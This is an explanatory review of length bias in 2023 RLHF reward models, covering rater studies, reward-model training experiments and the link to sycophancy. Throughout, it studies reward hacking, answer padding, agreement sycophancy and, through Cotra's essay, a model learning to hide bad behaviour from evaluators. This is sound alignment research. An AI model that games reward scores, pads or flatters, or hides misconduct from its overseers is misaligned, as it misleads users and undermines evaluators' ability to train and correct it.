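# Length and verbosity bias in 2023 reward models, and its relation to sycophancy

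## What does it mean for a chat model to please its evaluators?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its announcement listed the model's known faults, including that it was "often excessively verbose" (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI gave two causes: the people who ranked answers for the model's training "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive", and the training had run into "well-known over-optimization issues". The company did not quantify either cause or say which contributed more.

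Length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what the added content warrants. Added text that gives no further useful information is called padding. Length bias matters mainly because it bears on a wider hypothesis, called evaluator-pleasing here, that a model trained on people's judgments learns whatever those people approve of, including their mistakes. The hypothesis is better known from discussions of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Because chat models are trained on people's judgments, evaluator-pleasing is a suspected cause of both wordiness and flattery.

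### From comparisons to a score

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It used the same procedure that *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes for its earlier InstructGPT models, with slight changes to the data collection. The procedure starts from a model that has only learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on web pages. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate those examples. The result is called the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model.

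Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) argued in *WebGPT*, their paper on a model that answers questions by browsing the web, that imitation is unlikely to take a model far beyond the people it imitates. The next step therefore uses comparisons. A model produces several answers to one prompt, and a rater, a person who compares or scores answers, ranks them. This yields preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt with the winner labelled. The InstructGPT data covered about 33,000 prompts. Researchers use such data to train a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number for an answer.

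The link between the numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that an evaluator prefers either one is 50%. A gap of 1 point gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 73%, the figure Nakano and colleagues quote for their reward model, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Because the prediction depends only on the gap, adding ten points to every answer would not change it, and a score means nothing by itself until somebody fixes a zero. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI paper on summaries of Reddit posts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set zero at the average score of the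 human-written summaries.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its predictions match the labels. For each pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the model scored the winner one point above the loser, the loss is 0.31; if it scored the winner one point below, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger. The label records which answer won, but not why. Nakano and colleagues had their raters annotate individual claims and judge coherence and unsupported information separately, but trained the reward model on the final verdict alone and merged "much better" with "better". They also tried having it predict some of the other ratings, but this did not improve accuracy significantly. The model can therefore lower its loss by rewarding any feature that tends to accompany a win, whether accuracy, politeness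 or length.

In the last step, researchers start from the SFT model and train the policy, the model whose behaviour they want to improve. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Raters take no part in this step. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts for it, none with human labels, so the reward model's scores replaced raters' judgments throughout.

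The policy does not simply maximise the score. Stiennon and colleagues wrote the full reward for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, π^SFT the probability that the SFT model gave to it, and β a number that the researchers choose. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. It keeps the policy varied, and it keeps the outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model had its training. How strong the restraint is depends on β. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, a study of length in RLHF, used 0.04 as their standard setting. At that value an answer that has become a thousand times likelier than it was under the SFT model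 costs about 0.28 points, which is the gap that corresponds to a 57% predicted preference. A modest advantage in score can thus pay for a large change in behaviour. The penalty also measures only how far the policy has moved, so a drift into padding and a real improvement cost the same if they are equally unlikely under the SFT model.

Best-of-*N* sampling uses a reward model without any further training, by sampling *N* answers and keeping the one with the highest score. For WebGPT, it worked better than reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to an ordinary answer from the same model 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the model after PPO.

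RLHF spread because it worked. In 85% of comparisons, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size without the extra training. But most of that evidence came from OpenAI's own raters, who were making the same kind of judgment that had been used to train the model. Raters who had produced no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the preference was not peculiar to those who had, but this agreement would not reveal an error that raters share.

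### Where errors enter

A reward model can give a poor answer a high score because the raters misjudged similar answers, or because the model predicts the raters' judgments poorly.

Researchers had trouble with raters' judgment from early on. Stiennon and colleagues cite an earlier project whose raters liked summaries that the people running it thought were fairly poor. They responded with detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback, after which their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. Supervision can evidently bring raters' judgments into line with researchers' on a task as simple as summarising a post, where anyone can check the summary against the original.

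Longer factual answers are harder to evaluate. Nakano and colleagues asked raters to judge whether a cited source or common knowledge supported each claim, because having them research the claims themselves would have been slow and subjective. The researchers acknowledged that this procedure gives a model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even where those references misrepresent the evidence, and they thought they saw early signs of this in WebGPT. OpenAI researchers had thus described evaluator-pleasing as a likely by-product of their own method a year before ChatGPT.

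A reward model can imitate raters poorly even when they judge well, because it has limited capacity and sees a limited sample of comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues tested theirs by asking people to improve summaries with minimal edits and then checking whether the edited version scored higher. Their larger reward model preferred the edit 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. For edits that improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model's figure dropped to 62.6%, against 76.4% for people. People were also less reliable on these edits, perhaps because they liked length themselves or because a cut usually loses something. But the remaining 14-point gap comes from the reward model, and it appears almost nowhere else in the test.

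An error like this does limited harm in a model that only scores answers. It matters more when PPO optimizes for those scores, because PPO finds answers that exploit the model's errors as well as answers that are better. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against one reward model, with KL penalties ranging from weak to strong, and had raters compare the summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the predicted preference kept rising while the raters' actual preference fell, until the scores were negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

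Researchers call this over-optimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the regime in which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward, and treats it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value when people optimize for it. The paper uses "reward hacking" as a synonym. That term is often used more loosely to mean raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, and this looser meaning is more useful for discussing length. Padding can be reward hacking in this sense even if it doesn't make an answer worse.

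The KL penalty offers less protection than intended. Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which OpenAI cited along with Stiennon and colleagues for its remark about ChatGPT, replaced the human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model. The proxy score could then be compared with a known true score at every distance from the starting policy. The penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given distance, with no measurable gain in the gold score. This result comes from a synthetic set-up and one reinforcement learning configuration, so the penalty may still help elsewhere.

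Experiments of this design can show that a reward model disagrees with its raters, but not that the raters were wrong, since an answer that fools the raters counts as a success. Stiennon and colleagues treated raters' preferences as the truth, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a model in place of the raters. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's verbosity to both kinds of error, its trainers' preference for longer answers and over-optimization of the reward model, and the two need different remedies. A larger reward model or gentler optimization may correct a poor imitation of the raters, but if the raters themselves overvalue length, a better imitation will reproduce their mistake more faithfully.

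In earlier work at OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues reported that their models learned to write longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and supervised training in their 6.7-billion-parameter models. Raters still preferred the feedback-trained summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time once the analysis controlled for length. Singhal and colleagues list *WebGPT* as another paper that noted longer outputs, and say that the field had largely dismissed the increase as an artifact of PPO.

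### Cotra's worry

The argument that training on approval is dangerous predates ChatGPT and concerned much more capable systems. In a 2021 essay for the blog Cold Takes, *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Ajeya Cotra compared the people who train a powerful model to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are Saints, who sincerely want to help. Others are Sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, or Schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. The child has no references and must rely on interviews and work trials of the child's own design, which a competent applicant of any type can pass.

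Cotra argues that training is in the child's position because it selects models by their outward performance and reveals little about how they achieve it. Human evaluators will sometimes give high marks to bad behaviour that superficially seems good, and training then makes that behaviour more common. Her example is a model that gives financial advice and wins approval when its customers make money. It may learn to put them into Ponzi schemes, whose returns look superb until someone inspects them. Evaluators who discover this can withdraw their approval, but the correction might produce either an honest model or one that is better at hiding what it does, and if the model is skilled enough, the two would be hard to tell apart.

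Cotra also describes the optimists' replies. Many optimists doubt that such models will have long-term goals at all, and think that calling them saints or sycophants is too anthropomorphic. Some expect that a model rewarded for honesty when people can check its answers will probably stay honest when they cannot.

The reply about goals applies to only part of the argument. Cotra's Sycophant is a model that pursues approval, and a critic can reasonably ask for evidence that any model does this. But the claim that training favours answers that look good to evaluators doesn't depend on the model having goals. If raters choose the longer of two equally useful answers often enough, RLHF will tend to lengthen answers, even if the policy is only a set of habits. Evaluator-pleasing is this more modest hypothesis about what training favours, and OpenAI's remark about answers that "look more comprehensive"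 fits it closely.

### Two senses of sycophancy

Cotra uses "sycophant" broadly, for a model that seeks approval by any means. Much later research uses "sycophancy" more narrowly to mean agreement sycophancy, which is endorsing the user's views or self-assessment when they do not merit it. Some papers use both senses. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses the broad sense in its background section, for a model that "seeks human approval in unwanted ways", and credits that usage to Cotra and to Perez and colleagues. Its abstract defines sycophancy more narrowly, as matching a user's beliefs rather than giving truthful answers.

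The two senses also differ in whose approval the model seeks. Agreement sycophancy flatters the user who wrote the prompt, and it requires that user to have revealed something to agree with. During RLHF, however, the reward depends on a rater, who is often reading someone else's question and may not share that person's opinion. Approval-seeking covers attempts to please either the user or the rater.

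Most of the definitions researchers have since used are fairly narrow. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces several of them, from Perez and colleagues' finding that larger models more often repeat a user's preferred answer to ELEPHANT, a benchmark for excessive validation of the user's desired self-image. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures "regressive" sycophancy, the rate at which a model abandons a correct answer for an incorrect one when the user pushes back. It also uses ELEPHANT, which scores whether advice validates the user's emotions, accepts the user's framing, and avoids direct guidance. Avoiding direct guidance is as much a matter of manner as of agreement, so even the narrow sense isn't strictly about agreement.

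Models can also come to agree with users without being trained on approval. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that every base model they examined deferred to claims in the prompt before any fine-tuning, whereas dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent until later training.

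## Did human raters prefer longer answers, and were they wrong to?

OpenAI gave no figures for its remark that ChatGPT's trainers preferred longer answers. Other researchers published figures in 2023, mostly while studying other questions, such as whether crowdworkers notice factual errors. People in these studies tended to choose the longer answer, but the tendency ranged from strong to undetectable. It is harder to say whether they were wrong to, because a longer answer often contains more of what the reader wanted. The evidence that raters overlooked false statements is much clearer than the evidence that they rewarded empty words.

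### What raters chose

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a paper on simulating human feedback with language models, reported that its crowdworkers preferred longer answers, and listed this among its limitations. The workers, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, picked the better of two answers to an instruction. Of 34 people who took a 25-question qualification test, the researchers kept the 16 whose choices matched their own more than 70% of the time. (Elsewhere the paper gives the number kept as 13.) Such screening removes careless workers, but it would not remove any preference for length that the researchers shared.

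Dubois and colleagues used raters' preference for longer answers to explain a surprising result. Raters preferred the answers of their small model, after PPO, to those of an older OpenAI model in 55.1% of comparisons, but they preferred ChatGPT's answers to the older model's in only 52.9%. The researchers thought this was probably because they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. They may be right, but each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the 2.2-point gap could be due to chance.

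*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that crowdworkers gave longer texts higher scores until the texts began to repeat themselves, after which scores fell. The crowdworkers rated news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they thought important. They evidently disliked repetition, the crudest form of padding. But the pattern comes from comparing different texts, not from lengthening a given text and measuring how its score changed.

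Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, controlled answer length directly. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and edited by hand any version that did not fit its description. Half the versions ran to about 100 words and half to about 50. At each length, one version was correct, three contained factual errors of increasing number or severity, and two contained spelling or grammatical mistakes. The major errors were obvious. One sample answer on coping with stress includes the advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day and to take up "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

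Wu and Aji had 377 crowdworkers in the United States make 5,280 comparisons between these versions. A further 20 people, whom they call experts, made 200 of the same comparisons. The experts all held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so their expertise lay in reading English more than in the subjects of the questions. The researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If two answers have ratings *R*(A) and *R*(B), the share of wins to expect for A, with a tie counting as half a win, is

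$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. Some of the ratings were as follows.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

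Crowdworkers rated a correct answer 121 points lower when it was cut to half its length, but only 66 points lower when it stayed long and was full of major errors. Their ratings imply that they would prefer a long answer full of major errors to a short correct one about 58% of the time. For the experts, the figure is 31%.

Wu and Aji report that the experts chose the longer answer less often than the other judges did, but the experts' ratings still imply that a long correct answer would beat a short correct one 68% of the time, against 67% for the crowd. In five of the six pairs of versions that differed only in length, the experts' ratings are further apart than the crowd's. This difference is weak evidence, because the crowd's ratings are all close together, which suggests noisy choices, and the experts' ratings rest on only 200 comparisons. There is clearer evidence that the experts objected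 more strongly to falsehood than that they were indifferent to length.

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) tested how often a rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with human raters. Nakano and colleagues had collected 1,923 comparisons between pairs of WebGPT answers, and the rule agreed with the raters on 57% of them. On 637 comparisons between a WebGPT answer and one written by a person, it agreed 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. In a dataset from an earlier study, it agreed 48% of the time when both answers came from models and 61% when one came from a model and the other from a person.

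The rule of picking the longer answer did best on choices that Xu and colleagues collected from specialists, correctly predicting 68% of 129 comparisons. Two language models they trained on the WebGPT preferences did about as well on them, at 67% and 69%. If raters preferred longer answers simply out of ignorance or carelessness, the specialists should have shown that preference least.

### False answers in a confident style

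Some of the best evidence that raters can misjudge answers concerns style in general. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on large collections of ChatGPT's answers, then asked 71 crowdworkers to compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. Three workers judged each pair, and they rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

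The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. On Natural Questions, a standard test of factual recall, the larger model's score fell from 20 to 15 after it had trained on the broad collection of ChatGPT conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model without imitation training did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained one did so 81% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 57% to 98%. Gudibande and colleagues include an answer about reinforcement learning that is wrong throughout, though it has the same overview, bullet points and closing summary as ChatGPT's.

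Greater length is unlikely to explain why the raters judged the imitations generously. Longer answers are part of the style, but the imitations also came to resemble ChatGPT's answers in length. The correlation between their lengths rose from −0.11 to 0.62, close to the 0.67 between two separate ChatGPT answers to the same prompt. The evidence that the raters overlooked errors is indirect, because the factual test used different questions from the ones they saw.

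Hosking and colleagues measured how often crowdworkers missed factual errors, and found that they missed more when answers sounded assertive. Five models produced 1,500 answers, some with no special instruction and others with hidden instructions to use an assertive or cautious tone, or complex or simple language. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. In answers with no special instruction, the crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.3% and the researchers in 20.3%. The figures were 2.2% and 24.6% for assertive answers, and 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious ones.

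The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each instruction, and they had a hypothesis about the result and concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. But the gaps are too large for modest checking errors to remove. Factual errors and misreported source material also had little effect on overall scores. When Hosking and colleagues modelled how much each type of error lowered the scores given by a separate group, refusing to answer lowered them most.

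The researchers noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter, and thought that they contained fewer errors because they made fewer claims. Additional claims create more chances for error, but if raters catch only a small fraction of the mistakes, those claims will look like an improvement.

### When a longer answer says more

A defender of the raters can reply that it is still reasonable to prefer longer answers, because their length reflects how complete they are. Someone who asks why people go bald is better served by an explanation that covers several causes than by one theory, and covering several causes usually takes more words.

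A little algebra shows what is at issue. Suppose a rater's score for an answer is

$$\text{score} = a \times \text{useful content} + b \times \text{length}$$

and that in a given set of answers each additional word brings, on average, an amount *c* of useful content. Then the score rises with length at the rate *ac* + *b*. The term *ac* is the reward for informative length. The term *b* is what the rater gives for words as such, and a positive *b* is length bias. A study that records only which answer was longer and which one won can estimate the sum but cannot divide it. A rater who cares about nothing except content has a *b* of zero, and one who resents wasted reading time has a negative *b*. Both will still choose the longer answer most of the time if longer answers in the sample usually say more.

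The specialists in Xu and colleagues' study fit the defence of preferring longer answers fairly well. They were 13 people with degrees and work experience in fields such as biology, law and history, and they spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question. Xu and colleagues asked them to write a paragraph justifying each choice, then compared 50 of these paragraphs with 50 comments by WebGPT's raters. Completeness was the deciding factor in 12 of the specialists' paragraphs and 6 of the raters' comments. The specialists also mentioned factual accuracy more often, 36 times compared with 20. WebGPT's raters more often praised an answer for being concise or specific, and one complained that an answer was "overly detailed".

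Xu and colleagues call the correlation with length spurious, which seems premature for the specialists. They knew the subject, took their time and gave completeness as a reason, so they may have chosen longer answers because those answers left less out. The contrast with WebGPT's raters is only suggestive, however, because the specialists may have judged a long answer complete before working out what it covered, and because the two sets of comments concern different questions.

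Wu and Aji found something similar when they asked separately about accuracy, helpfulness and language. On helpfulness, which they defined to include the depth of the answer, the experts rated the long correct version 229 points above the short one, which implies a win rate of 79%. Crowd raters put it 62 points ahead. Wu and Aji note that a preference for length was to be expected, since the judging criteria included level of detail. Raters who choose a 100-word answer over a 50-word one under those criteria are following their instructions.

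### What a length control can settle

Researchers can separate the two terms in several ways. They can compare answers of equal length, or adjust for length statistically, and see whether the preference for one model survives. They can add words that carry no information and see whether the score goes up, which isolates *b*. They can also see whether people who know more, or who have time to look things up, prefer long answers less than hurried crowdworkers do, in which case the crowdworkers' preference was probably a mistake.

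The length control that Stiennon and colleagues applied to their Reddit summaries is still a useful example of the statistical approach. They estimated how much a summary's chance of being preferred depended on being longer than the alternative, then calculated what the result would have been without that advantage. They attributed about a third of the gain over supervised training to length, and estimated that, after the adjustment, the feedback-trained summaries would be preferred to human-written ones about 65% of the time.

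These figures show that training taught the model more than just to write longer summaries, but they do not show that the third due to length reflected no real improvement. The adjustment removes the whole of *ac* + *b*, including whatever the longer summaries gained by covering more of the post. If most of the added length was informative, the adjusted 65% understates how much better the summaries were, whereas if most of it was padding, 65% is closer to the truth and the unadjusted figure was too high. This is especially hard to judge for summaries, because they are supposed to leave things out and readers can reasonably disagree about how much.

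The same paper's test with edited summaries comes closer to isolating *b*. People preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time even when the edit had made it shorter, so careful raters will usually accept a shorter summary if it is better.

### How close the 2023 studies came to testing padding

None of the five studies from 2023 had people choose between an answer and a longer version that added no information. That is the most direct test of length bias in human raters, and without it the size of *b* has to be inferred from other evidence.

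Wu and Aji also asked raters to judge accuracy separately. The long and short versions of the correct answer were both free of factual errors, so they should have scored about the same. Crowdworkers rated the long version at 1056 and the short one at 963, which implies a 63% win rate for the long version. Experts rated them at 1180 and 1040, which implies 69%. Completeness is a much weaker defence here, because nobody had asked the raters which answer said more. Some may have taken "accurate" to mean containing more correct facts. Still, length seems to have raised the accuracy ratings without making the answers more accurate, and the experts were no less susceptible than the crowdworkers.

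The crowdworkers were also poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, which left them little to judge by except how an answer looked. On this scale, they rated a 50-word answer with several major errors at 955 for accuracy, only 8 points below the 50-word answer with none.

Hosking and colleagues' error counts are also relevant to padding, because repetition is a clear form of it. Crowdworkers marked 3.2% of the answers written without special instructions as repetitive, and the researchers marked 5.1%. The figures were 1.2% and 10.5% for assertive answers, and 3.2% and 15.2% for answers in complex language. The exact rates mean little, since 15.2% is only about nine answers out of 60. But the gaps qualify the earlier finding that scores fell once texts began to repeat themselves. Raters marked down the repetition they noticed, and a confident or learned tone seems to have kept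 them from noticing much of it.

A rater who doesn't notice that a paragraph restates the one before has no reason to lower the score, but may have no reason to raise it either. Padding raises the score only if the rater mistakes the repetition for new content. Hosking and colleagues did not test whether raters made this mistake.

The evidence comparing experts with crowdworkers is mixed. Wu and Aji's graduates penalized false answers far more than the crowdworkers did, but liked length at least as much. Xu and colleagues' specialists were the only raters with both ample time and the knowledge to check an answer, and they chose the longer one more often than WebGPT's crowdworkers did, though on different questions. If knowledge and time reduced the preference for length, the experts should have favored longer answers less than the crowdworkers did. It is more likely that, at least in question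 answering, much of the preference was for fuller answers, and that the serious mistake was giving those answers credit for facts nobody had checked.

Dubois and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred longer outputs, but this preference could come from length bias or from an honest interest in detail. Gudibande and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the question either, because the longer answers also had lists, summaries and an authoritative tone.

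### Why a hurried rater might go by length

The crowdworkers in these studies worked fast. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for scoring a pair of texts and reported a median rate of more than £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent less than a minute and a half reading the prompt and both texts and scoring them. Those who marked errors received £0.60 a pair, so they had less than three minutes. They were instructed to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they probably couldn't have done much of that for two texts in the time, with six other kinds of error to look for. Wu and Aji made crowdworkers wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, and their experts took about two minutes over each one.

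A rater with limited time needs a quick way to judge quality. Length is visible at a glance, whereas checking whether a claim is true may take longer than the whole task allows. Length is also a reasonable sign of quality in human writing, because a person who writes three good paragraphs on a subject has generally had to know something about it and put in some effort. It is less reliable for language models, which can produce a third paragraph as easily as a first, whether or not that paragraph adds anything.

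Some evidence suggests that raters form a general impression first and fit the details to it. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these down for relevance, but they also marked them down for factual accuracy, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that annotators find more errors in a response once they have decided it is bad. The same process could favour an answer that looks thorough.

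This account explains why hurried people rely on appearances, but not why they would rely on length in particular. WebGPT's raters liked concise answers, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the raters mentioned conciseness so often because it is easier to judge than completeness or truth. A busy reader can take brevity as a sign of competence just as readily as length. Which one raters prefer probably depends on the instructions, the task, and whether the short answers in the sample are concise or just lack substance. Hosking and colleagues also cite a study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, even though 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. This was attributed partly to verbosity, but people still preferred the human answers more often than not.

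Part of the problem lies in how researchers collect judgments, which they can change. In Hosking and colleagues' study, some raters checked each answer for a list of specific errors before giving it an overall score. Their scores followed the errors more closely than those of raters who gave only an overall score. Most preference data records only an overall judgment of this second kind.

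## How did reward models come to score length?

Preference labels usually favour longer answers only slightly, yet reward models trained on them can give scores that rise steeply with length. In October 2023, Singhal and colleagues examined this gap by training reward models on three public datasets. They concluded that the models learned very little from most comparisons, which left length as one of the few patterns that were easy to learn. Their evidence is stronger for one dataset than for the other two.

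### Who supplied the labels

In the WebGPT dataset, people chose between two answers to the same question. Nakano and colleagues hired 56 contractors, most of whom had at least an undergraduate degree, and the five most productive supplied about half the data. Each comparison took about ten minutes, so these raters were much less hurried than typical crowdworkers. Their instructions ranked additional helpful information above avoiding irrelevant information. A contractor who followed them would often have had good reason to choose the longer answer.

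The second dataset comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each pair contains two answers to the same technical question, and the one with more upvotes counts as preferred. Singhal and colleagues used 100,000 of these pairs and 19,600 from WebGPT.

Nobody compared the answers in the third dataset. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had a language model write two replies to the same conversation, using one prompt with a short note calling for a helpful reply and another with a note calling for an unhelpful one. The reply to the "helpful" prompt automatically counted as the winner. Yang and colleagues advised wording the two prompts as similarly as possible, so that the replies would differ in little besides the intended quality. Singhal and colleagues used 40,000 of the helpfulness pairs.

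| Dataset | Source of the labels | Pairs won by the longer answer | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Hired raters | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack Exchange | Readers' upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | The prompt behind each reply | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

Accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score.

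The longer answer was preferred more often in RLCD, which used no raters, than in the other datasets. The cause must be the language model's writing, since its replies to the "helpful" prompt tended to be longer. A reward model can therefore learn to reward length without copying any evaluator's mistake. For the evaluator-pleasing hypothesis, this means that a reward model's length bias alone does not show that a person was fooled.

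### From a slight tilt to a strong correlation

Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between length and score within sets of eight answers to the same prompt, then averaged the results. This rules out the possibility that the correlation arises only because some questions call for long answers and also attract high scores.

A correlation of 0.72 doesn't mean that the reward model prefers the longer answer 72% of the time, and it can't be compared directly with the 55.7% in the labels. Suppose a reward model had learned nothing except to add a tiny amount to the score for each extra word. It would predict a preference barely above 50% for almost any pair, but its scores would correlate perfectly with length. The correlation depends on how much else affects the score. If *k* is the spread in scores that comes from length, and *s* is the spread that comes from everything unrelated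 to length, then

$$\rho = \frac{k}{\sqrt{k^2 + s^2}}$$

At 0.72, the WebGPT figure, *s* is about equal to *k*, so everything unrelated to length moved the scores about as much as length did. At 0.55, the figure for Stack Exchange, *s* is about one and a half times *k*.

A rough conversion puts the labels and the scores on the same scale. If lengths and scores both follow something like a bell curve, the chance that the longer of two answers also gets the higher score is

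$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

This gives about 76% for WebGPT, 69% for Stack Exchange and 73% for RLCD. By this estimate, the reward model favoured the longer answer much more consistently than the labels did, and the increase was largest for WebGPT, whose labels favoured longer answers least. The estimate is approximate, partly because the eight answers were newly sampled from a model rather than taken from pairs in the dataset.

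Turning raters' noisy preferences into scores is likely to make a length bias more consistent. If raters choose the longer of two otherwise similar answers 56% of the time, an accurate reward model will predict 56%, which means scoring the longer answer slightly higher every time. Those scores predict the raters' choices correctly, but they cause problems when PPO or best-of-*N* sampling optimizes for them, because a small but consistent advantage is easy to exploit.

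### What the models learned from each pair

To find out why length mattered so much, Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs through training. They ran each reward model over its training data five times, where their ordinary models had needed only one or two passes. After each pass they recorded how far the preferred answer outscored the rejected one. They left out the first pass because it was noisy and averaged the rest:

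$$\bar{c} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{e=2}^{5}\left[r_e(x, y^{+}) - r_e(x, y^{-})\right]$$

Here *y*⁺ is the preferred answer, *y*⁻ the rejected one, and *r*ₑ the reward model after pass *e*. A large positive average means the model's scores strongly favored the preferred answer, and a large negative one means they strongly favored the rejected answer. For most pairs the average was close to zero, so the model had barely learned to tell the two answers apart.

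Singhal and colleagues then grouped the pairs by this average and calculated how often the longer answer had been labeled better in each group. The more confidently the model agreed with the labels, the more often the longer answer had been labeled better. Where it confidently disagreed, the shorter answer had usually been labeled better, but the model had relied on length and scored the longer one higher. It still made these mistakes after several passes over the same pairs.

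Part of this result follows from the correlation. If length has a large effect on scores, most large score gaps will favor the longer answer, whether or not it was labeled as better. The finding that most pairs stayed near zero is more informative, because it suggests that the models learned few other patterns that they could apply with confidence. Singhal and colleagues propose that strong length bias is a symptom of this failure to learn.

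A comparison across the datasets gives their proposal some support. If the correlation depended only on how often the longer answer was preferred, it should have been strongest on RLCD and weakest on WebGPT. Instead, it was strongest on WebGPT, where the reward model was also least accurate. Nakano and colleagues' raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so no model could have predicted all of their choices, but the reward model's 61.5% accuracy is still only about six points better than always picking the longer answer. However, there are only three datasets and they differ in many ways, so the ordering could easily be a coincidence.

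Singhal and colleagues found that increasing the reward model's size from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters made it only marginally more accurate. When they trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, presumably because a short refusal is often the most harmless answer. Reward models evidently have no built-in tendency to favour length, and the direction of the bias depends on the training labels.

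### Balancing the data

If the bias comes from labels that favor longer answers, balancing the labels by length should remove it. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens. If the preferred answer was, say, 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they discarded the surplus at random. After this, length alone no longer predicted which answer was preferred.

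They also tried two other changes to the training data. First, they kept only about half the pairs, those on which an earlier reward model had been least confident. Second, they added 25% more data by pairing rejected answers with answers to different questions. The rejected answer counted as the winner in these pairs because it was at least on topic. The table gives each reward model's accuracy, then its correlation with length.

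| Training data | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| With off-topic pairs added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing the training data by length removed the correlation between length and reward, but left the reward model little more accurate than chance. A model that ignores length should lose some accuracy on a test set where longer answers win more often, but not this much. The smaller training set is unlikely to be the main reason, because balancing would have discarded only about a ninth of the pairs if longer answers were favored to a similar degree at every difference in length. The simplest explanation is that the original reward model had learned little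 that predicted preferences independently of length.

The Stack Exchange model lost its correlation with length but still predicted 61.9% of the labels, so a reward model can learn something useful from preference data without relying on length, at least when the data contains other learnable patterns.

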